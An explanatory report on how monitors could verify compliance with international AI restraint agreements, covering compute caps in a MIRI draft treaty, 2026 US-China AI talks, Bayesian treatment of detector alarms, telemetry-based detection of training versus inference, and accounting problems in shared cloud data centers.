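# Ambiguous evidence in monitoring compliance with AI restraint agreements

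## What monitors of an AI restraint agreement would have to show

An AI restraint agreement is an agreement between states that limits how they train, run or house advanced AI systems. None is in force, although researchers have drafted such agreements and the United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. Any such agreement would need a monitor to find out whether states keep the rules. The monitor might be a rival state with its own satellites and informants, or an international body with inspectors. Checking compliance would be hard because most of what a monitor could observe at an AI data center has both a lawful and an unlawful explanation. For example, a hall of chips that draws full power for three weeks could be running a forbidden project or a popular chatbot.

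Diplomats have argued for decades over ambiguous evidence about the range of missiles, the yield of underground explosions and the purpose of factories. Monitors of an AI agreement would face similar ambiguity, starting with the quantity that most proposed rules would limit.

### Compute and the rules that would limit it

Compute is the amount of calculation that a chip or a project performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision typically used in training. Since data centers hold chips of many makes, analysts convert their totals into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined peak speed.

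Developers use compute for training and inference, and the same chips do both. Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the model without changing them, as when a chatbot answers a question.

States might agree on four main kinds of rules. They could cap training compute, the FLOP used to make a model, or cap the number of chips a state or company may own or gather in one place. They could also specify where large numbers of chips may be located and who may inspect them, or limit what a finished model can do, such as how well it scores on a test of helping someone build a weapon. Inspectors can count chips if they can find them. Training compute is harder to verify because it adds up over weeks and leaves no mark on the hardware, so inspectors also need to know how the chips were used during that time. Capability is harder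 still, since a test score depends on the test and on how hard the testers try.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes specific limits in a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and supervision, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could concentrate more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices.

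Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, they would need about four years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10^22. Someone who obeys the chip rule therefore could not practically complete a banned run, but could complete one that needs approval on a rack in a back office. The cap is also low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models openly released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so both would have exceeded it. They chose a cautious cap because, they argue, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

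The draft also covers facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later take over part of the inspectors' work. The draft also restricts capability, since its first article forbids the parties to develop artificial superintelligence "by any means". Inspectors could not apply that rule by itself, because nobody can tell in advance which advance would produce superintelligence, so the draft uses the numerical limits as a proxy.

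The draft also restricts research, which it acknowledges is controversial and "normally a bad idea". The reason is that better algorithms make any fixed compute cap less effective. The draft uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a model that would once have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP could be trained under a cap of 10^24. Monitors would check compliance with the research rule through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which is conceivable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would also check that supervised training runs use approved methods, and would treat a novel algorithm as evidence of forbidden research. But a developer could claim that an engineer found the improvement by accident while tuning an approved method.

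Scher and colleagues call many of their figures best guesses and allow for a procedure to resolve disputes. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

### Where diplomacy stands

The talks between Washington and Beijing cover much less than this. The two governments discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* called it one of the summit's most important results, but warned that competition over chips and military uses left it vulnerable to worries about intent, access and verification. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national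 security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how this would work. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue inside the existing trade talks.

Within a week, the US and China had agreed to the proposal. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries announced a channel for AI-related incidents and work on military crisis communications. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version in a few sentences, which cover a dialogue on risks and benefits, a further round in November, and the channel.

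Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits anything. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that they have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and so are not arms control. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to try to reduce the risk of accidental escalation. This purpose is modest but has some bearing on ambiguous evidence. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help each side clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. The precedents are not encouraging, though. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

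Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centers abroad. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has said how the military agreement will work in practice. The agreement does not cover training, chips or facilities.

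Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November a group of Chinese and Western experts published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries could check each other's commitments. They ask how broad aims can become concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss three approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing. The paper is not binding, and by early December 2026 there was no sign of a later agreement. It was also unclear whether the dialogue round promised for November had taken place. The two presidents were to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

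### Correct declarations and complete ones

If the politics changed and a treaty like the MIRI draft came into force, states would file declarations about their data centers and training runs. The monitor would have to check that these declarations are true and that they leave nothing out, which nuclear inspectors call correctness and completeness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of AI verification on the same division and splits each of the two checks into two parts.

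To show that a state's declarations are correct, the monitor must first establish that the declared models and their outputs were produced as the state claims. For example, it might check whether a company trained a model on the reported data with the reported 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The monitor must then establish that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a score below some ceiling on a test of dangerous skills. Both checks start from a definite claim that the monitor can test, for example by rerunning part of the declared computation and seeing whether the results match.

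To show completeness, a monitor must account for all chip use at the data centers it knows about, and rule out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips that could serve the same end. The first task is bookkeeping, but small errors matter. A data center with 10,000 H100s could perform at most about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP is 1.3 percent of that. A monitor that can estimate the site's total activity only to within a few percent could miss one or two such runs. For hidden sites, the monitor has to argue from not having found any, and the strength of that argument depends on how well it searched.

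The two jobs also depend on each other. A truthful declaration does little to show compliance if the state is hiding a second data center. And accounting for compute at a known site works only if the declared entries are correct, since a state could hide an illegal run by overstating the compute its legal work used.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence that monitors could use. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices: taps on the network cables between chips, and sensors that record physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the ordinary work of intelligence agencies. The layers that rely on people could start soon. They judge that a determined state could probably circumvent the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. Their analysis covers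 only large-scale work, defined as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so it would not apply at a treaty's smallest thresholds.

A monitor can certify that a model complied with a rule, but not that the model is safe. Even if the model undoubtedly stayed under a compute cap or a test score, that cap or score may have nothing to do with the danger that worried the negotiators.

### Four questions in one accusation

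A monitor that accuses a state of breaking the agreement makes several claims at once, and the evidence may be strong for some and weak for others. The owner of the data center with 10,000 H100s, for example, has declared that it serves a chatbot. The monitor's power sensors show that for three weeks its power use lacked the daily rise and fall expected from a chatbot's users. At half of peak speed, the chips performed about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, nine times the cap in the MIRI draft.

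Monitors would have to show what the chips in the building were used for. The chips may have trained a new model, or they may have run a long queue of inference jobs that no customer was waiting for, such as summarizing a million legal documents. This is a question of fact that better instruments would help answer.

Now suppose the owner opens the logs and they show only inference. The company used an existing model to write practice problems, then trained a second, smaller model on them with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The company is well under the cap if the cap covers only the computation that changes the second model's parameters, but far over it if the cap also counts the compute used to prepare the training data. Even a monitor who knew every operation that every chip performed could not tell whether the company had complied, because that depends on which computation the treaty counts, and the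 treaty may not specify this.

Monitors would also have to show what caused the event. The same record could come from a secret training run planned by managers, a clerk who filed last year's declaration by mistake, an engineer who started a job without permission, or a faulty sensor that registered activity while the chips were idle. These causes call for very different responses, and a state that ordered a secret run would have good reason to blame a clerical error.

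Finally, monitors would have to attribute the act to a particular state, which in the legal sense means holding that state responsible for it. The building may be in one country, the chips may belong to a company from another, and the customer renting them may come from a third. An engineer's finding about who typed the command does not settle which state is responsible. The current dispute over distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, illustrates this. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the outputs of American models, and added that this was likely done with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless. Even if the accusation were true, being aware of an act is less than ordering it, and a treaty would have to specify whether awareness is enough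 to make a state responsible.

A government can be confident of each step in an accusation and still be wrong about the whole, because the doubts accumulate. If the monitor is 90 percent sure of its answer to each of the four questions, given its answers to the earlier ones, the chance that the whole accusation holds is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent.

### What makes evidence ambiguous

Evidence is ambiguous when it would be unsurprising whether or not the state had broken the rule. The flat power record is ambiguous in this sense. People also use the word more loosely for three other difficulties, which are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

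Evidence may be missing. If the power sensor was offline for those three weeks, the monitor has nothing to interpret, and the remedy is a spare sensor or a visit. But the gap can itself be a clue. Baker and colleagues note that a state which refuses to cooperate may be presumed to have something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could define the refusal as a violation of procedure. The monitor could then establish a procedural violation even if it couldn't tell whether the state had broken the restraint itself. If a genuine power cut caused the gap, the monitor still has nothing to interpret.

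A vague rule causes disputes even when everyone agrees on the facts. The Shenzhen understanding is an example, as far as one can judge from Bessent's account. In one sentence quoted by AsiaOne, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). In another, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Neither version defines involvement, so the parties could disagree about whether an officer who approves two hundred targets in a minute is involved. Resolving these disputes would require better drafting rather than more sensors.

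Deception poses a different problem because the monitored state can shape the evidence. A state that knows how the monitor distinguishes training from inference can break up a training run so that it resembles customer traffic. This may leave ambiguous evidence or, if the deception succeeds, evidence that seems to show compliance clearly. The monitor therefore cannot treat innocent-looking evidence from a rival's data center as it would treat evidence about a natural phenomenon, which no one is trying to disguise.

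### What an alarm is worth

How much should an ambiguous sign change the monitor's mind? Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the answer. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99. For an alarm from a test, the rule reads:

*odds of a violation after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)*

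The detection rate is the share of real violations that the test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activities that it flags. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and it measures how strongly an alarm indicates a violation. If the ratio is 1, an alarm provides no evidence either way.

A monitor might start with a 1 percent suspicion that a given data center is breaking the cap, and use a test with a 99 percent detection rate and a 3 percent false-alarm rate. (These figures are illustrative, not measured error rates of any real detector.) The likelihood ratio is 99 ÷ 3, or 33, so an alarm raises the odds of a violation from 1:99 to 33:99, or 1:3, which is a 25 percent chance.

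Many people are surprised that even this good a test produces mostly false alarms, which happens because honest data centers far outnumber cheating ones. Of the 10,000 data centers this monitor watches, 100 are cheating, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 3 percent of the 9,900 honest ones, or 297. Three out of four of the monitor's 396 alarms therefore come from honest operators.

If the two tests are independent, a second alarm raises the odds of a violation by another factor of 33, from 1:3 to 11:1, or a probability of about 92 percent. Independence means that a mistake by one test does not make a mistake by the other more likely. A second alarm adds much less if the second test tends to go wrong in the same cases as the first. The table assumes that the second test still catches 99 percent of real violations, and varies only how often it repeats the first test's mistakes.

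| What the monitor has | Odds of a violation | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No test result yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One alarm | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Two alarms, independent | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| Two alarms, where the second repeats 30% of the first's false alarms | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| Two alarms, where the second repeats 90% of the first's false alarms | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |

A government's initial suspicion matters as much as the test, and rivals will differ in how suspicious they are. After the first alarm, a hostile government that had put the chance of a violation at 10 percent would raise it to 79 percent, while a friendly one that had put it at 0.1 percent would raise it to 3 percent. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same alarm, and each could find the other's conclusion absurd without acting in bad faith. More evidence would eventually bring their estimates closer, but they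 may have to decide what to do before it arrives.

Deception makes the test less informative by raising its error rates. If a cheating state learns to disguise its training so that the test catches only 30 percent of violations, an alarm raises the chance of a violation from 1 percent to about 9 percent, instead of 25 percent. The disguise reduces the value of silence even more. With the original test, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance of a violation from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent. With the weakened test, it lowers the chance only to 0.7 percent, which gives the monitor almost no reassurance. A state could also fill its data centers with permitted work that sets off the test. If this raised the false-alarm rate to 30 percent, an alarm would indicate only a 3 percent chance of a violation, and the monitor would soon learn to ignore alarms.

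This arithmetic is the best argument for having several layers of verification, but it also shows where the argument could fail. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent". That is plausible for the equipment, since a broken power meter does not break a network tap. But a large scientific simulation could draw steady power and send heavy traffic between chips, much as training does, and so set off both alarms even if both instruments were working perfectly. The monitor would then be close to the bottom row of the table while believing it was in the middle one. A simulation is unlikely to prompt an employee to report that managers had ordered a secret training run, though such a report could still be based on a grudge or hearsay.

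## Telling training from inference on the same chips

Monitors can enforce a cap on training compute only if they can tell when chips are training. This is difficult because a chip that trains a model first runs it, as it would for inference, then does extra work to change the model's parameters. Monitors have to look for traces of the extra work.

### What the chips do

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and must read the model's parameters from memory again for each one, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts the power draw at 80–90 percent of a chip's rated maximum during prefill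 and 40–60 percent during decode. A busy service mixes the two phases, because the software starts on one customer's prompt while still writing another's answer. Power then rises and falls with the number of open requests.

A training step begins with a forward pass, which resembles prefill. A batch of text goes through the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software compares these predictions with the tokens that came next and expresses the error as one number, the loss. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The optimizer update then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A long training run repeats this step many thousands of times.

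In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass needs about 4N because it does two calculations of that size, one to find the gradients of each layer's own parameters and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. Training uses both passes and so needs about 6N, three times as much as inference, which uses only the forward pass. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is about 1.9 × 10^11 FLOP per token for training and 6.4 × 10^10 for inference. Updating the parameters adds little because it happens once per batch, not once per token.

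Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that this ratio gives monitors a lasting advantage, because a developer cannot train on a given number of tokens without using the extra energy. That seems right, but a monitor who reads only a power meter does not know how many tokens the chip has processed, and an inference job that handles three times as many tokens does just as much arithmetic. Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved from memory, does not reliably distinguish training from inference either. Of the 286 non-training set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari compared on an H100, 101 (35 percent) fell within the range typical of training, and prefill on some language models matched training almost exactly.

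The pattern of power over time is more useful, because it repeats with each training step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the optimizer update stands out most. During the update, the chip mainly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw briefly dips.

Training also takes more memory than inference. Inference needs the parameters, at about two bytes each, and some working data for each open request. Training also needs the gradients and the running averages that the optimizer keeps for every parameter. A common recipe takes about 16 bytes per parameter in all. A model with 32 billion parameters occupies about 64 gigabytes for inference, which fits on one 80-gigabyte H100, but about 512 gigabytes for training, which needs at least seven. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes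 training a model of that size with the parameters, gradients and optimizer data divided among many chips to fit them in memory.

Chips that train a model together must combine their gradients before each update, which for a large model means exchanging tens of gigabytes per step. The answers produced by inference are text, which takes up only a few bytes per token. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference. For example, an operator could connect 128 chips to each other with fast links but give the group only a slow link to the outside, fast enough for text but not for gradients. The MIRI draft treaty would let its technical body impose limits of this kind. These limits would not reveal training within a group, because inference on a large model also needs fast links between chips.

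### Two detectors

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying a chip's work from its power use was "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state. Two experiments from 2026 measured how well this classification works on a small scale.

In the larger study, Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-center chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory in use and traffic to the rest of the computer. The readings do not include the AI model or its data, which should make them easier for companies to accept.

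Rahman and Tajdari then cut the records into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as how regularly the power rose and fell. They used a random forest, which takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, to label each window as training or not. On runs not used to fit the model, 98.2 percent of the labels were correct. The detection rate was 98.9 percent and the false-alarm rate was 3.06 percent, so most alarms would still be false if violations were rare.

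At that false-alarm rate, a chip running only permitted work all day would set off about 88 alarms across its 2,880 windows. Waiting for several alarms in a row would not help if one customer's workload resembles training, since it may set off the alarm all day.

The detector worked well on new hardware if it had been fitted to a variety of chips. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight chip models and tested it on ordinary workloads on the ninth, it was right more than 99 percent of the time. But versions fitted to a single consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data-center chips. A monitor would therefore want sample recordings from the kinds of chips it expects to inspect, and a state that designs its own chips would have to supply them.

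Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the supply cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings. Training accounted for 510, divided equally among three common ways of training 17 openly available models, and 170 were of the same models doing inference. The other 250 covered 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and was right 97 percent of the time on models it had not been fitted to. The probe's high speed mattered little, since keeping only one measurement in 256 barely affected the result.

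Both teams found that deliberate disguise lowers detection in the hardest cases.

All of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings contained at least one complete update, and they chose some settings to ensure this. Large runs can update far less often. In one of the INTELLECT-2 runs, eight updates took about 22 minutes, or one every 165 seconds, so a random five-second recording would catch an update only about 3 percent of the time. A longer recording would solve this, and the backward pass leaves its own trace between updates. Still, the 97 percent figure is weak evidence about such a run until someone tests one.

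Neither experiment came close to the scale a treaty would mostly cover. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one server, while frontier developers use many thousands. They expect large training runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to exchange so much data. This is plausible, but none of their nine readings measures the direct links between chips, so their detector could pick up that exchange only through its side effects. They also did not test inference for many users at once, which is how commercial services normally run and produces the mixed power draw that Wilkins and colleagues describe. Both experiments used only Nvidia chips, although a monitor in China would also encounter Huawei chips.

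The readings may not be trustworthy either. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot forge what the chips report. Gargiulo and Kulp do not rely on the operator's software, but their probe requires physical access and would need protection against tampering.

### Inference that helps to train a model

Even a detector that never mistook a forward pass for a training step would miss much of the compute that developers now use to make models, because that compute goes into inference.

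This was a minor issue when most training was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large, fixed collection of text. Pretraining consists almost entirely of forward and backward passes. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason and write code, the model first generates answers, called rollouts, to a set of problems, usually several for each problem. A program then scores them, for example by running the model's code. A training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model generates a new set. Generating rollouts takes only ordinary inference, with no gradients or weight updates.

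Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, explain that generating answers takes so much computing because the model changes with every update, so the developer has to keep generating new answers instead of reusing old ones. Several teams have measured how much it takes. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a figure for a small model on four chips, *SortedRL* (2026) gives one for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, measured the training of 32-billion-parameter models at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and ByteDance. Jaghouar and colleagues found that their inference machines performed about 4.5 times as many FLOP as their training machines.

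| Source | What the developer trained | Share spent on generating answers | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* | 1.5-billion-parameter model | at least 50% | time |
| *SortedRL* | answers up to 16,000 tokens | up to 70% | computing resources |
| He and colleagues | code model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | time |
| He and colleagues | math model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | time |
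| He and colleagues | answers up to 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | time |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | 32-billion-parameter model | about 82% | FLOP |

Most of these are shares of time, whereas the proposed caps count FLOP. The two measures differ greatly because decode leaves much of the chip idle. If a developer trained once on every token the model generated, generation would take a quarter of the FLOP (2N of every 8N), even if it took nine-tenths of the time. The share in INTELLECT-2 is much higher, presumably because the developers did not train on everything the model wrote. Jaghouar and colleagues note that only a small part of the output carries a strong training signal, and they expect inference's share to grow as the problems get harder.

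Reinforcement learning can also now take a large share of the compute used to train a model. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, an announcement from the coding-assistant company Cursor, reports that the compute used after pretraining exceeded that used to pretrain the underlying model. If generation took the same share of this later compute as in INTELLECT-2, inference made up more than 40 percent of all the compute that went into the model.

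Developers often generate the answers on different machines from those that update the model. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems that run both steps in parallel on separate hardware. For INTELLECT-2, volunteers around the world generated the answers, some of them on consumer-grade chips, while a central cluster did all the updates and sent out new parameters. Each transfer was about 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average. An inspector at a volunteer's site would have correctly found only inference. The limits on outside links might not have helped much, because the volunteers sent back text rather than gradients and received a new copy of the model about every half hour.

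Generating answers for reinforcement learning leaves some clues. He et al. report that a run returns to the same problems 50 to 100 times, and that 75 to 95 percent of the tokens in an answer can be reused from the previous attempt. Chips that finish early may sit idle until the longest answer in the batch is done. In one of their measurements, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the generation phase. But an inspector would have to read the prompts to notice the repetition, and companies would resist that. Other batch jobs can cause similar idle time, and engineers are trying to eliminate it because it wastes money.

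Synthetic data is harder to trace. A model writes examples, and the developer can store them for months before training another model on them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with about 10 percent going to the final training runs of released models. The share was about 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to synthetic data, experiments, unreleased models and other research. These figures measure spending rather than computation and do not list synthetic data separately, but they suggest that a rule covering only final training runs would leave out most of the computing that produces a model.

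Small fine-tunes, in which a customer adapts an existing model to its own documents, cause the opposite difficulty. A good detector would correctly flag them as training, but few people would consider them dangerous. Many customers use low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. The backward pass then skips most of the parameter gradients, so the job uses about twice as much compute per token as inference, instead of three times as much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that the update is also shorter and harder to detect. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to 10 million tokens this way takes about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. A cloud company would have to run some 3,600 such jobs to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a single run would need approval under the MIRI draft. Rahman and Tajdari treat whether a chip is training as the basic question for governance.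 To enforce a cap on compute, the monitor also needs to know which model each job trains and how much compute that model has received in total.

Continual learning removes the boundary between training and inference. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor updates its coding model while customers use it. The company collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions, turns their reactions into scores, adjusts the model's parameters and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. When a customer asks the model to fix a bug, the same forward passes provide the service and produce the training data, so nobody could divide those operations between training and inference by examining the chips.

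### A billion solutions

A difficult case can test the MIRI draft's definition of training. Suppose a company uses 10,000 H100s to generate a billion solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Its model has 100 billion parameters and the solutions average 10,000 tokens, so the job takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the draft's threshold for banning a training run. The job lasts a little over three weeks if the chips run at a tenth of their peak speed, which is within the range that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning.

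A second company, in another country, buys the solutions and keeps the best 1 percent. It trains its own copy of the same model on them, which takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is enough to require approval but below the 10^23 FLOP at which the draft bans further training of models that existed before the treaty.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" and give fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. On the most natural reading, the first company has not conducted a training run, because its model never changed. The second company has conducted a small one and, with approval, has complied. The draft mentions "data generation" only in its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, not in the definition that the thresholds rely on.

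Now suppose the companies work in rounds. After each batch of solutions, the second company updates the model and sends it back, and the first uses the new version to generate the next batch. This is reinforcement learning, which the definition explicitly mentions. A monitor could reasonably treat the whole arrangement as one process that optimizes parameters, using about 2.06 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and accuse both companies of breaking the ban. However, the first company's chips do almost exactly the same work as before.

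Negotiators could accept this result and count the generation as training only when updated parameters come back. An inspector could check the rule by seeing whether the model changes during the job. But the rule would be a poor guide to what the solutions contribute. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the text a model generates during reinforcement learning as another store of what it has learned, besides its parameters. If the title's claim holds widely, a file of solutions can give someone who took no part in a training run much of its benefit.

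A rule based on purpose would count the generation if the company intended the solutions for training. The chips would do the same work if a homework website had ordered the solutions, so the monitor would need contracts, emails or witnesses to establish the company's intention. The solutions might also be used for training without the company having intended it, for example if it published them for students in March and a stranger trained on them in September.

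Counting all inference would remove the need to determine its purpose, but it would ban ordinary services. A 100-billion-parameter model reaches 10^24 FLOP after 5 trillion tokens, and Jackson and colleagues describe trillions of tokens already passing through Cursor's products.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking that nobody is using an existing model for dangerous work is much harder than checking whether someone is creating a new one. They considered the problem manageable because models in August 2025 did not clearly seem capable enough for inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. The billion solutions complicate this argument because, in that case, inference produces the material for a new model.

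The draft gives monitors another way to approach the case, because a developer seeking approval for a run above 10^22 FLOP must first disclose all the training data. Inspectors could ask the second company where its solutions came from, then require the compute used to generate them to be declared. This would not work for smaller runs, which need no report. For larger runs, it would depend on honest records of where the data came from, and in this example half of those records are in another country.

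## Shared data centers and computing work spread across sites

Most of the examples so far involve one owner doing one kind of work in one building. Commercial data centers usually have many customers. Thousands may rent chips in the same building, and one customer may rent chips in several buildings. A monitor then has to find out whose work each chip was doing, and whether work in different places belonged to the same project.

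### Who knows what in a cloud

A cloud provider rents out chips by the hour, month or year. In a multi-tenant cloud, many customers share the same building and network. A customer might order four servers with eight chips each. The provider's scheduling software finds free servers and isolates them from other customers' servers, and the customer logs in remotely to run its programs. When the rental ends, the provider wipes the servers and rents them to someone else. In one week, the same server might check a bank's transactions for fraud, simulate proteins for a university and fine-tune a start-up's chatbot.

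Only the customer knows what the programs are for. The provider knows which account rented which chips, for how long, and who paid. It also collects telemetry, such as each chip's power draw, temperature, and volume of data sent. An outside monitor knows much less. Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, and a meter on the incoming power line measures all customers' power use combined. Other customers' use could hide the flat three-week power record that looked suspicious at a one-customer site.

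Much of this secrecy is lawful and even compulsory. A hospital is not allowed to let outsiders read its patients' records, and a drug company does not want competitors to learn which molecules it is testing. Some recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data and code in memory so that the provider's engineers cannot read them. A customer's refusal to let a monitor see its workload is weak evidence of a violation, because an honest customer, such as a bank, would refuse too. Scher and Thiergart suggest also using confidential computing to let inspectors run agreed tests on a model without seeing its parameters.

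The information a monitor needs can also be split between several suppliers. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that joins the chips in two data centers 83 kilometers apart into one cluster. QTS provides the data centers, Zayo provides the cable between them, and WhiteFibre sells the combined service. The cable is dark fiber, which means the tenant attaches its own equipment to bare strands, so the cable's owner ordinarily has no record of the traffic. A monitor might have to ask QTS about power, WhiteFibre about customers, and the customers about their work.

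### Customers behind customers

The provider may not know who is using its chips. Some customers are brokers that rent chips in bulk and resell access to them, and a broker's customer may be another broker. One large account may therefore serve hundreds of users, and several small accounts may all serve the same user. People have ordinary reasons for buying this way. A start-up may get a better price from a broker, and a large company may rent through a subsidiary because it has not yet announced a product.

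When a laboratory rents computing power abroad, more governments become involved. A Brazilian laboratory might buy time from a broker in Singapore on chips that an American company keeps in Norway. Norway could inspect the building, Singapore could demand the broker's customer list, and the United States could question the chips' owner, but none of them could reconstruct the transaction alone. A restraint agreement would also have to specify which country's limit the work counts against. Otherwise Norway and Brazil might both declare it, one because the chips are there and the other because the laboratory is, or each might leave it to the other and the work would go uncounted. The United States faces a related difficulty with the restrictions it announced in November 2026 on chips that Chinese entities rent abroad, since a data center can apply them only if it knows who is behind an account.

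Banks deal with a similar problem through know-your-customer rules, which require them to check a client's identity and find out who ultimately owns a company. Cloud providers could run the same checks, which would identify who signed the contract but would be less useful for identifying who uses the chips. A consulting firm may legitimately run a client's work under its own name, and a multinational's staff may log in to one account from a dozen countries.

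### Making the totals add up

A monitor can avoid some of these problems by starting from the chips instead of the customers, so that it does not need to know in advance which customer to suspect. In compute accounting, the monitor estimates how much work the chips at a site did in total, then checks whether the declared workloads add up to that amount. If they do, and the declarations are true, none of that work could have gone to a large undeclared project.

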